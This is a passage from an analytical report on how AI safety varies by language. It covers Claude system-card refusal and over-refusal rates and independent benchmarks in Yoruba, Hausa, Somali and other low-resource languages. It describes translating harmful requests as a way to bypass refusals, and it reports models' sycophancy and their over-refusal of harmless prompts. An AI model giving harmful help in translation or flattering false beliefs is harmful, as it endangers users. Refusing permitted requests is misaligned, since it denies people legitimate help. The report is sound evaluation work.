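| Nov 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 0.41 | 0.25 | −0.16 | November rows only |
| Feb 2026 | Sonnet 4.5 | 1.40 | 2.66 | 1.26 | February rows only |
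| Feb 2026 | Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.61 | February rows only |
| Feb 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 0.52 | 0.34 | −0.18 | February rows only |
| Feb 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 0.89 | 0.36 | −0.53 | February rows only |
| Apr 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 1.63 | 0.64 | −0.99 | April rows only |
| Apr 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.00 | 1.64 | −0.36 | April rows only |
| Apr 2026 | Mythos Preview | 2.36 | 2.47 | 0.11 | April rows only |
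| Jul 2026 | Opus 5 | Not separate | Not separate | Unknown | 3.66% across seven languages |

Mandarin did better than English in six of the eleven rows that have both figures. The gap doesn't shrink steadily over time because there was hardly a gap at the start. Opus 4.1, the oldest model in the table, was already slightly safer in Mandarin than in English, while the later Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were slightly safer in English.

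On the November test, Sonnet 4.5 gave about 15 harmful answers per thousand requests in Mandarin, compared with 7 in English. The difference is less than one percentage point, but the Mandarin rate is more than twice the English rate, so whether the shortfall counts as small depends on the measure. The Korean rate was higher still, at 19 per thousand.

Some of these gaps are probably noise. Anthropic doesn't give error margins for single languages, but the margin for Mythos Preview's combined result is ±0.12 points. Each language supplies about a seventh of the answers, so its margin should be roughly √7 times as wide, or about ±0.3 points. Mythos Preview's gap of 0.11 is well within that. By the same reasoning, Sonnet 4.5's shortfall in Mandarin and Opus 4.6's advantage are probably real.

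Comparing rows from different cards is misleading, because Anthropic keeps changing the prompts. Between February and April, Opus 4.6's harmful rate in English rose from 0.89% to 1.63%, though the model was the same. According to the April card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic had added prompts about illegal drugs and reorganised those on self-harm, eating disorders and child abuse. In February it had added prompts about explosives. Each revision changed some scores by about as much as the gaps between languages.

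The April card is still the best evidence that the gap is small. Anthropic reports minimal differences between languages for Mythos Preview, and the figures support this, with harmful rates ranging from 1.94% in Hindi to 2.47% in Mandarin. The model also failed often enough that a concentration of failures in one or two languages would have been visible. It gave inappropriate answers to more than a quarter of the drug prompts, which accounts for nearly all of its lower overall score compared with Opus 4.6. Whatever made the model too permissive about drugs in English seems to have affected the other six languages almost equally.

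### Why English sometimes comes last

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both produced harmful responses most often in English, the opposite of what the 2023 studies found. The over-refusal results may partly explain this. The figures below all come from the April card, so the models were tested on the same prompts.

| Language | Opus 4.6, harmful (%) | Opus 4.6, over-refusal (%) | Sonnet 4.6, harmful (%) | Sonnet 4.6, over-refusal (%) | Mythos Preview, harmful (%) | Mythos Preview, over-refusal (%) |
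|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.63 | 0.39 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 2.36 | 0.03 |
| French | 0.84 | 0.61 | 1.71 | 0.24 | 2.22 | 0.04 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.96 | 0.27 | 2.03 | 0.05 |
| Mandarin | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.64 | 0.37 | 2.47 | 0.08 |
| Korean | 0.49 | 0.81 | 1.22 | 0.43 | 1.99 | 0.08 |
| Hindi | 0.41 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| Arabic | 0.29 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 0.49 | 2.10 | 0.05 |

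Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 tend to refuse harmless requests most often in the languages where they give the fewest harmful answers. Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers least often in Arabic and Hindi, and it refused harmless requests in those two languages almost three times as often as in English. These models therefore seem to refuse more readily in some languages, whether or not the request is harmful.

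In February, Anthropic noticed the higher over-refusal in Arabic, Hindi and Korean, and suggested that the model balances caution slightly differently across languages. It described the harmful-request results as relatively similar across all the languages. The differences are small, but the ranking of languages on harmful requests is nearly the reverse of their ranking on over-refusal.

Extra caution doesn't fully explain the difference. The two error rates for Opus 4.6 add up to 2.0% in English, which is still the worst result, and to between 1.2% and 1.5% in the other languages. Translation might account for some of the remaining difference, but Anthropic doesn't offer an explanation.

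Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, gave harmful answers more often in all five other languages than in English on the November test, and its over-refusal rate was no lower in those languages. In Korean, for example, its harmful rate was 1.92%, compared with 0.69% in English, and its over-refusal rate was 0.05%, compared with 0.03%. It seems to have been slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones outside English, which is the older kind of safety gap but much smaller.

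### A test that nearly every model passes

These tests can miss differences between languages because the models get almost everything right. In November 2025 Anthropic described both the harmful and the harmless sets as nearing saturation, even with the new languages. A model that answers 99.7% of prompts correctly in English could do somewhat worse on difficult requests in another language without its average moving much.

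An experiment by Anthropic shows how misleading an easy test can be. Its ordinary test has about 6,000 handwritten prompts. For the February card, Anthropic generated harder versions, with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts for each of 14 policy areas. The purpose of the harmful requests was better hidden, and the harmless ones included elaborate justifications or an academic framing.

Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04% of the ordinary harmless prompts in English, and Opus 4.6 refused 0.37%. On the harder harmless prompts, Sonnet refused 8.50% and Opus only 0.04%. Sonnet tended to treat a long, detailed background story as an attempt to make a bad request look legitimate. The ordinary prompts did not reveal this weakness and made Sonnet look slightly better than Opus. The harder harmful requests made less difference, and Opus 4.6 still gave harmless answers to more than 99% of them.

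Anthropic ran the harder prompts only in English, so these results can't show whether a gap appears on harder requests. GPT-4's gap between English and Mandarin on MultiJail had earlier widened sharply when an adversarial instruction was added.

Long conversations would also leave more room for a gap between languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, compares single requests with conversations in which a simulated user tries to steer the model over several turns. Without product-specific instructions, Opus 5 responded safely to 99.28% of single requests about suicide and self-harm, but behaved appropriately throughout only 69% of the conversations. For child safety, the figures were 100% and 86%. The two kinds of test use different grading standards, so the lower scores don't reflect difficulty alone. A language could still be ten points behind English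 in long conversations and level with it on single requests, but Anthropic doesn't break down the conversation results by language.

The July card doesn't break down results for single requests by language either. Opus 5 gave harmful answers to 3.66% of these requests across the seven languages. If that figure is a plain average of the rates for each language, as in the earlier cards, the rate could be 10.6% in one language and 2.5% in each of the other six. Nothing suggests that this happened. Anthropic attributes the model's slightly lower score mainly to overly detailed answers about illegal substances and disordered eating, much as it had blamed drug prompts for Mythos Preview's score.

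The figure also depends on where people use the model. On Anthropic's chat service, which adds safety instructions before each conversation, Opus 5's harmful rate fell to 1.46% and its over-refusal rate rose from 0.09% to 0.47%. These figures also combine languages, so they don't show whether the instructions help Mandarin speakers as much as English speakers.

Newer models don't always do better on these tests. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. A gap between languages could therefore reappear in a later release, and a score that combines languages might not reveal it.

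### Values in ordinary conversations

Refusal tests also leave out most of what people use chatbots for. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* examined 309,815 real conversations in which people gave Claude subjective tasks, such as advising on a new job or a conflict with a friend. The sample included roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages most common on Anthropic's chat service.

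The researchers grouped the 3,307 values that earlier work had identified in Claude's answers into 339 broader ones. For each conversation, Claude then labelled which of the 339 values the answers expressed. Some values, such as warmth and encouragement, often occur together, so the researchers could compress the labels into four scales. One scale runs from deference (accommodating what the person wants) to caution (guarding against possible harm), and another runs from warmth to rigour. The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so that differences in what people ask would affect the results less.

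Claude's position on these scales varied by language. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it more often affirmed the person's ideas and work. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

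On the scale closest to safety, Claude was most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic. Caution in the values study mostly means responsible guidance and attention to possible harm, which a model can offer while still helping. This result is therefore compatible with the refusal tests, where both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused more often in Arabic than in English. In Arabic, the same model could be quicker to refuse a sensitive request but less likely to volunteer a warning in an everyday conversation. A low rate of harmful answers in Arabic doesn't show that Arabic speakers get advice as careful as English speakers do.

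The study is weaker evidence of a safety gap than a matched test would be. Deference and caution varied less across languages than warmth and rigour did, and the four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values. Claude also did the labelling, and it may detect a value such as politeness or accuracy more readily in some languages than others. Even a real difference might be appropriate, since languages have different conversational norms. Anthropic says it doesn't yet know how much of the variation is desirable.

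### Has the gap narrowed?

In 2023, GPT-4 already refused plain harmful requests in Mandarin almost as reliably as in English, so a gap near zero in 2025 would be only a small improvement.

Another comparison suggests more progress. Claude 3 was about nine points less safe in Mandarin than in English on a small part of XSafety, and no later Claude model shows a gap close to that size in Anthropic's tests. But the two sets of tests use different prompts and grading, so they can't show how much of the fall from nine points to roughly zero comes from better models. Rerunning XSafety or MultiJail on the current models, with one judge for both old and new answers, would give a better estimate.

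The result for Claude also does not extend to every model. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two small models from 2024 that anyone can download, were still less safe in Mandarin than in English when the Munich group tested them on plain requests, with a gap of ten points for Llama.

The evidence therefore suggests that recent Claude models handle single, clearly harmful requests almost as safely in the other languages Anthropic tests as in English. The gap has probably narrowed somewhat since 2023, but no consistent series of measurements shows by how much.

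### Ability in Chinese, Swahili and Yoruba

Anthropic has published figures on ability for a wider range of languages than it has on refusal. An older version of *Multilingual support*, its guidance page for software developers, gives each model's score on a knowledge exam in 14 languages as a percentage of that model's English score. The newer version does the same for more recent models. Haiku is the smallest of the three model lines in both versions.

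| Model | Version of the page | Chinese (%) | Swahili (%) | Yoruba (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Older | 97.1 | 89.8 | 80.3 |
| Opus 5.5 | Newer | 99.3 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Older | 96.9 | 91.1 | 79.7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Newer | 98.5 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Older | 94.2 | 78.3 | 52.7 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Newer | 97.7 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Fable 5.2 | Newer | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

The ability gap appears to have narrowed in all three languages, and by the most points in Yoruba, where it was widest. Haiku 4.5's Yoruba score was little more than half its English score, while Haiku 5.5's was 87% of its English score. The gap in Chinese was smaller to begin with, and in the Opus line it fell from 2.9% to 0.7%.

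The test changed between the two versions, though. The older scores come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which professional translators had put into the 14 languages. The newer ones come from Global-MMLU, which extends the same exam to 42 languages. Anthropic also ran the newer models at their highest effort setting and left out questions that went unanswered or that its safety filters blocked, up to 1.7% of the total for any score. Some of the improvement may come from these changes, but a rise as large as Haiku's in Yoruba is probably mostly real.

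Expressing scores as a percentage of English also makes strong models look more alike. Opus 4.5 averaged 90.77% across the 14 languages on the translated exam, so a better model has little room to improve. Once a model's English score is close to the maximum, any improvement in another language brings the ratio closer to 100%. Guessing inflates low scores, because MMLU questions have four options and a model that understood no Yoruba would still get about a quarter of them right.

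Among the three models that appear in both the older table and the November 2025 refusal results, ability in Chinese doesn't predict the safety gap in Mandarin very well. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally good at Chinese, at 97.1% and 96.9% of their English scores, but Opus was slightly safer in Mandarin than in English and Sonnet slightly less safe. Haiku 4.5 was weaker at Chinese than either, yet had a smaller safety shortfall than Sonnet. Three models with gaps this small can't establish a general rule, but the results suggest that once a model is good at a language, the rest of its training affects refusal more than a few extra points on an exam.

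Anthropic's published refusal tests don't include Swahili or Yoruba. The higher exam scores mean that the newer models can understand more requests in these languages and give more useful answers, but the scores don't measure how often the models refuse harmful requests.

### Why Mandarin might have caught up

Mandarin has far more text online than most languages, which probably helps. Aziz and colleagues found that refusal rates in small open models fell steeply in languages that make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. But text volume doesn't explain the order of the languages in Anthropic's tests. Aziz and colleagues put Arabic and Hindi between 0.1% and 1%, well below Mandarin, yet Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers less often in those two languages than in Mandarin. Anthropic calls its training mix proprietary, so the proportions in its training data may differ from those of the web. Most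 likely, all seven languages have enough text for refusal to carry over, and more text makes little difference beyond that point.

Anthropic's researchers raise a similar possibility about values. They suggest that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data, or that the data in some languages may contain an unusual share of certain kinds of text, such as professional writing. They say they don't know which properties of the training data cause the differences.

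Developers may also fix problems their tests reveal. While training Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model was refusing too many harmless prompts, traced the problem to prompts containing images, and reduced it in later training. Something similar could happen with a language once it is routinely tested. But two results count against this as the main explanation. Opus 4.1 did well in Mandarin even though Anthropic released it before adding other languages to the tests. Opus 4.5 came out before Anthropic added Hindi, but when Anthropic tested it in Hindi three months later, its harmful rate was 0.17%, the lowest of the seven languages. Anthropic may have tested both languages earlier without publishing the results, but being in the published tests can't have produced these scores.

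Better translation and grading could make Mandarin look safer without any change in the models. When people rather than a model graded some of the XSafety answers, ChatGPT's gap in Mandarin was half as large, though this may partly reflect which issues were chosen. But Llama-2's gap roughly doubled, so more accurate grading doesn't always make Mandarin look safer.

The last two explanations concern China, and both are conjecture. Chinese developers have an obvious reason to create safety data in Mandarin, and some of this data already existed in 2023, when XSafety used it. Other companies could have trained on such data where it was public. Anthropic lists public datasets and text generated by other models among its sources for Opus 5 but doesn't name them, so there is no way to trace an effect on Claude.

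China also has security requirements for generative AI services, which include tests of what the models produce. They appear in TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, and GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard that followed it. These requirements give Chinese developers a reason to test refusals in Mandarin. They don't apply to Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China, so they could have affected its results only indirectly, for instance through published data. Measuring their effect on Chinese models would require comparing the same developer's models from before and after the rules, in both Mandarin and English.

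Such a comparison would have to separate different kinds of refusal, because the Chinese rules cover political content as well as harms such as discrimination. A model that declines to discuss a political subject in Mandarin may be following those rules, but a test like Anthropic's could count that as over-refusal. A high pass rate under the Chinese rules is therefore not evidence that a model refuses requests for dangerous help as reliably in Mandarin as in English.

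## 2026: the languages that remain far behind

Anthropic's published refusal tests cover seven languages, all with a lot of text online. For languages with little text online, most of the 2026 evidence comes from independent researchers and companies that sell language data. They report large safety shortfalls in many of these languages, but garbled translations and nonsensical answers distort their figures far more than they would in Mandarin.

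### Ten models in 78 low-resource languages

The study with the most languages appeared on 19 October. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Most earlier studies compared a model's unsafe-response rate in English with its rate in another language. Migone instead starts from the requests that a model answered safely in English and counts how many of those it answers unsafely in translation:

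bypass rate = requests answered safely in English but unsafely in the other language ÷ requests answered safely in English

In a hypothetical test, a researcher sends a model 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Hausa. The model answers 90 of them safely in English, but gives unsafe answers to 27 of those 90 in Hausa. The bypass rate is 27 ÷ 90, or 30%. The other ten requests are excluded because the model already answers them unsafely in English, so the rate measures only what a person could gain by translating a request.

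The ten models' average bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, so even the best model gave unsafe answers to more than a fifth of the requests it had handled safely in English. In 2023, GPT-4 had an average harmful rate of 35% in four low-resource languages. Its bypass rate would have been about the same, since it refused nearly every request in English. The two studies used different languages and requests, so this comparison can't rule out improvement, but Migone's range gives no sign that the gap has closed.

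The bypass rate can be above zero even when there is no safety gap, because it counts requests answered safely in English but unsafely in the other language, and ignores the reverse. Suppose a model answers ten of 100 requests unsafely in English and a different ten unsafely in Hausa. It is equally safe in both languages, but its bypass rate is 10 ÷ 90, or 11%. Chance can produce this result, since models often answer the same request differently on different tries. Sending the English requests twice and calculating the bypass rate from the first run to the second would show how much of the 21.9% to 44.4% is noise.

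Migone also has a commercial interest in the subject. A press release from Welo Data (2026), which sells multilingual training data, lists Migone as the company's vice-president of research and innovation. Welo Data benefits if developers decide they need more of this data.

Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes an earlier study that also tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The company's white paper on that study has the same main title as Migone's paper, so the two probably share data. If so, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

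The earlier study took prompts from five public datasets, including AdvBench, MultiJail and HarmBench, and translated them with commercial software. People checked a sample of the translations. Some of the prompts were harmless or merely controversial. The models produced more than 210,000 answers, or about 266 per model in each language, and an automated grader marked them safe or unsafe. Welo Data reports that the grader agreed closely with human experts but gives no figure.

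Compared with English, the rate of unsafe answers rose by 20 to 25 percentage points in the models that deteriorated most and by less than 6 points in the group that changed least. A small gap does not mean a model is safe, because the group that changed least already had high unsafe rates in English and was not safe in any language. The increase was also much larger for some kinds of harm than for others. For hate and discrimination, unsafe rates rose from below 10% in English to between 40% and 50% in several low-resource languages.

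### Language families and broken translations

Migone found that the risk across the 78 languages was concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same across models. In the earlier study, the worst were Niger-Congo, which includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, and Nilo-Saharan, which includes Luo and Dinka. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in these families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. Word order, the one grammatical feature that Welo Data tested, made no meaningful difference.

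An increase in odds is larger than the corresponding increase in the rate. If a model gives unsafe answers to 30% of requests in a low-resource Indo-European language, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Raising the odds by 60% gives 0.69, which is a rate of 41%. Raising them by 90% gives a rate of 45%.

Some of this pattern may come from the translations. Migone reports that degenerate translation confounds the ranking of families, so the data can't show how much of a family's high rate comes from the models and how much from broken prompts. A broken translation can lower the rate by removing the harmful part of a request, or raise it by removing the words that a model has learned to refuse while leaving enough for it to guess the rest. A muddled prompt is also likely to get a muddled answer, which an automated grader may misjudge.

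The differences between models are stronger evidence. The worst families are broadly the same across models, but the pattern varies by model, and this variation remained statistically significant under every control Migone applied. If all ten models received the same translations, as they did in the earlier study, bad translation can't easily explain why one model does poorly on a family that another handles fairly well. It could still explain part of the difference if some models handle broken text better.

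### Why the models change rank

Migone calculated the bypass rate using three different methods of limiting the comparison to requests that were safe in English. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method, although all three methods estimated the same quantity from the same answers.

A hypothetical comparison of two models shows how this can happen. One reasonable scheme uses, for each model, all the requests it answered safely in English. Another uses only the requests that both models answered safely in English.

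| Out of 100 requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 90 | 60 |
| Of those, unsafe in Hausa | 27 (30%) | 15 (25%) |
| Safe in English for both models | 60 | 60 |
| Of those, unsafe in Hausa | 12 (20%) | 15 (25%) |

Model B looks safer under the first scheme and Model A under the second. Model A handled 30 requests in English that Model B did not, presumably the harder ones, and it failed on half of those in Hausa. These failures count toward Model A's bypass rate but not Model B's, because Model B had already failed on the same requests in English. The bypass rate alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing between models.

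### Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala

*LSR*, the benchmark for West African languages that Godwin Abuh Faruna published in March 2026, is much smaller. Faruna tested one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 14 harmful requests in each of five languages. The requests covered physical harm, poisons, targeted violence, and harmful questions presented as history or folklore. To measure the loss of refusal, the paper defines "refusal centroid drift":

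drift = 1 − (refusal rate in the other language ÷ refusal rate in English)

The values printed in the paper are simple differences between the two refusal rates and don't follow this formula. For example, the paper reports that Igala lost 55% of the English refusals, but the formula gives 61%. The last column below applies the formula to the paper's approximate rates.

| Language | Refused (%) | Approximate number out of 14 | English refusals lost (%) |
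|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 13 | 0 |
| Yoruba | 55 | 8 | 39 |
| Igbo | 50 | 7 | 44 |
| Hausa | 40 | 6 | 56 |
| Igala | 35 | 5 | 61 |

Faruna notes that the ranking fits the amount of data available, with Yoruba best covered and Igala, spoken by about two million people, hardly covered. But the results for the two languages differ by only three requests.

The English requests also differed from those in African languages in their framing. The English ones were blunt questions, while Faruna wrote the others directly in each language and set them in familiar contexts, for example by asking the model to speak as a traditional ruler. This tests phrasing that a person in Nigeria might actually use, but a fictional setting can weaken refusal in English too. Faruna acknowledges this effect but concludes that language matters more, without giving refusal rates for English requests with the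 same framing.

The grading probably exaggerated the gap as well. A program looked for standard English refusal phrases, so if Gemini declined in Yoruba, the program could record the answer as harmful help. It also treated any answer shorter than 20 words as a likely refusal, so it could make the opposite error and count brief harmful answers as refusals. Faruna documents one harmful answer in each of the four languages, which is good evidence that the safeguards can fail there, but the benchmark is much weaker evidence of how often they fail.

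*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (October 2026) adds to the doubt about the size of the gap. It tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an earlier version of the model Faruna used, gave harmful answers 7 percentage points less often in Yoruba than in English and 1 point less often in Pidgin. Google may have made the later version less safe in Yoruba, but differences in prompts and grading more likely explain why the two studies' results differ. The gap was clear for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, whose rate of harmful answers rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba.

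### When a low harmful rate means confusion

Three of the six models in the Yoruba and Pidgin study seemed much safer in Yoruba than in English. Cohere's Aya 101 gave harmful answers 35 percentage points less often in Yoruba, but it scored only 0.28 for comprehension of the language. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* attributes the lower rate to this poor comprehension and gives the same explanation for the other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B.

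Llama's rate of harmful responses was 23 points lower in Yoruba than in English, but 12 points higher in Pidgin. Qwen's was 12 points lower in Yoruba and 15 points higher in Pidgin. Pidgin is close enough to English for both models to follow.

Somali accounted for 0.0056% of pages in a recent Common Crawl archive, about one three-hundredth of the share for Dutch, according to Axadle's *Somali Was Deliberately Written Down; AI Is Learning It by Accident*. The article also describes SomaliBench, for which the researcher Khalid Yusuf Dahir sent 100 harmful requests to four small open models. One model refused all 100 in English but only 7 in Somali. The most any model refused in Somali was 60.

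In most of the failures, the models answered in the wrong language, wrote broken sentences or responded to a different question. The first model's 93 failures therefore overstate how often it gave harmful help. Dahir translated and checked the prompts alone, so their wording may have caused some of the confusion.

Some models do well even in languages with little text. In further tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss each gave harmful answers to 0.9% of translated requests in Amharic, compared with 0.3% in English. Apertus-70B's rate was 9.0% in Amharic and 4.3% in English. But it got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts, so the 9.0% covers only the minority of answers that could be graded.

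The rates for Qwen and gpt-oss are lower than one might expect given Oppong and colleagues' finding that harmful prompts in Amharic barely moved the activations of smaller models towards refusal. A large safety gap is therefore not inevitable in low-resource languages, at least on plain translated requests.

### Agreeing with the user in 38 languages

A model can also cause harm by agreeing with something false or dangerous, and refusal tests don't measure this because the user hasn't asked for anything forbidden. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the tendency to endorse whatever the user believes. If someone writes that seat belts kill more people than they save, a sycophantic model agrees.

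In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. They wrote 150 prompts on each of 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities, and machine-translated them into 38 languages. They tested each model on all 4,950 prompts in every language.

The models didn't write any answers. For each prompt, the researchers supplied one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, and calculated which the model found more probable. This avoids having to grade broken sentences in a language such as Lao. A reply's score is the average log-probability of its tokens:

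score = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability that the model assigns to the first token, p₂ the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The average matters because each extra token lowers a reply's total probability. Suppose the agreeing reply has four tokens with a probability of 0.4 each, and the disagreeing reply has ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The total log probabilities are −3.7 and −6.9, which favours the shorter reply. The averages are −0.92 and −0.69, so the model counts as disagreeing. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply has the higher average.

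The researchers sorted the languages into 19 high-resource languages and two groups they call low-resource (14 languages) and zero-shot (5 languages). The zero-shot languages, which include Khmer, Lao and Burmese, are almost absent from the usual instruction data. The low-resource group includes Hindi and Urdu, so it has more text available than the languages in most of the other studies.

All six models were more sycophantic in the zero-shot languages than in the high-resource ones. The difference ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. In the low-resource languages, however, Sarvam-M was slightly less sycophantic than in the high-resource ones, and Google's Gemma 3 was only 0.8 points more sycophantic. Shah and colleagues attribute these results to training aimed at the low-resource languages, though that training evidently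 did little for Khmer or Lao.

The models' gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was also no smaller on dangerous subjects. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 points on safety-critical ones, such as illegal activities and drug use. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a failure of safety training to carry over. It could also mean that the models don't understand the text, since poor comprehension would affect every topic about equally.

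A model that understood nothing and chose at random would agree half the time. Incomprehension alone could therefore raise a low sycophancy rate to about 50%, but not to the more than 70% that several models reached on safety-critical topics in zero-shot languages. Those models may favour agreement itself, or the agreeing replies may be easier to predict because they repeat more of the user's words.

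Two fluent speakers of each language reviewed the translations and gave the same rating 90.2% of the time, but that agreement doesn't show that they found the translations good. The test also doesn't measure what the models would write if they could answer freely, so its percentages don't predict how often a Khmer speaker would receive a sycophantic reply.

### Medical errors without an attacker

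Language errors can harm people even when their requests are innocent. Digital Trends' *AI has a safety problem nobody is ready for* gives two examples from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation confused smallpox with syphilis and turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

Digital Trends took the examples from *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (Chandran, 2026), a report for the news site Rest of World. The research behind them is probably *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025), which classified the errors that a publicly available translation system made on medical text in Amharic and Tigrinya. The researchers then tried two ways of preventing errors before translation: rewording the original sentence and translating it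 through another language.

These failures come from a lack of ability, so refusal training would not prevent them. An accurate, carefully worded English instruction can become dangerous when software translates it for a patient. Few human translators work in these languages, as Nigatu and colleagues point out, so a clinic may have nobody to catch the mistake.

Chatbots that answer medical questions directly can fail too. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compared the clinical answers of six models in English and Hausa. Five were small enough to run on local computers, and the sixth was a leading commercial model. On the study's scale, a score below zero means an answer is harmful. The five local models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while the commercial model stayed out of the harmful range.

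An average of −0.03 is only just harmful, but it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of failure. The models specially trained on medicine often produced nothing usable in Hausa, and one of them, MedGemma 4B, timed out on most prompts. Two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, more often gave answers that could hurt someone. Some models replied in an unrelated African language. A patient can see that a blank or foreign answer is useless, but may need medical training to recognise a fluent wrong one.

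### Is the divide closing?

Developers now advertise support for more languages and report higher scores in them. *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* (Olofsson, 2026) argues that the gap persists despite these claims. Olofsson, who works on AI governance at the United Nations and writes in a personal capacity, calls it a "dataset fallacy" to assume that a language's speakers are included once their language is in the training data. A model that can translate a sentence into Yoruba may still be unable to give reliable public health advice in that language.

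On this argument, higher scores can even hide the problem. Companies and international bodies decide what data to collect and what counts as a working system, usually without the speakers, and governments then use the scores to justify putting the systems into clinics and public services. Olofsson adds that no major jurisdiction requires a high-risk system to work equally well in all the languages of the people it serves. If a system fails in one of those languages, the developer may have broken no rule and the published score may not change.

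The claim that the gap isn't closing depends on particular measurements, unlike the point about control. Olofsson cites SAHARA, a 2025 benchmark covering 517 African languages, which found that models did far worse in most of them, including Hausa and Kinyarwanda, than in English. For safety, the article relies partly on a 2026 benchmark of West African languages that appears to be Faruna's, so this citation adds no evidence beyond the same 14 requests per language. The article also cites Facebook's approval of Swahili advertisements that called for ethnic violence, but that case dates from 2022 and concerns a moderation system.

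The main reply is that models are getting better at these languages. TechRadar's *AI training is unlocking obscure languages* reports that Google's Gemini Pro scored above 4.5 out of 5 for text in Kinyarwanda, one of the languages in which SAHARA had found a wide gap. The figure comes from RWS, which sells language services. Anthropic's newest Claude models also do nearly as well in Swahili and Yoruba as in English on a translated knowledge exam. It now looks wrong to claim that the ability gap isn't closing for the best models, at least in these three languages.

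But only a small minority of languages have such results. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation covers fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) cites a 2025 study that found meaningful coverage of only 42 African languages across the models it compared. Just four of them (Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy) had any consistent support. Most of the progress has also been in the leading models, so a clinic that runs a small model on its own computer may benefit little.

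Exam scores also don't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues more broadly that a model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still cause harm in a country where nobody has tested it in the local language and people cannot challenge its decisions.

Governments and companies have begun to respond, though only with voluntary measures. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, developers were presented with a set of commitments that includes testing models in several languages. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call this a massive step forward but warn that it could become a box-checking exercise.

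African developers have also begun to write their own tests, which is closer to what Olofsson asks for. In July, the mobile industry body GSMA and the data-science platform Zindi released 4,216 adversarial prompts in eight African languages, from more than 300 contributors. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, Swahili and Hausa make up more than half of the prompts. The organisers published no results for any model, so the collection can't yet show whether the safety gap in these languages is closing.

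## 2026: whether the gap follows a language's resources

A model does not always become less safe as text in a language gets scarcer. The shortfalls in Yoruba, Hausa and Somali fit that pattern, and if it held generally, models would be safest in English and least safe in languages such as Javanese and Swahili. But in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested recent models with MultiJail, the same requests that Deng and colleagues had used in 2023, and found that more than a third of the model set-ups were least safe in English.

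The Stanford group published its paper in May 2026 and revised it in August. The group sent the 315 MultiJail requests, in all ten languages, to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. It ran each model at up to four settings of temperature and a related control, which determine how random the choice of each word is. This gave 61 configurations, each a model at one setting. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, for a total of about 1.9 million answers.

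OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged the answers on a scale from 5 (a clear refusal) to 1 (directly usable harmful instructions), with 0 for incoherent or irrelevant answers. A score of 4 or 5 counted as safe. Only 0.7% of answers were invalid or missing, so including them barely changes the unsafe-response rate.

### Separating the model, the language and the request

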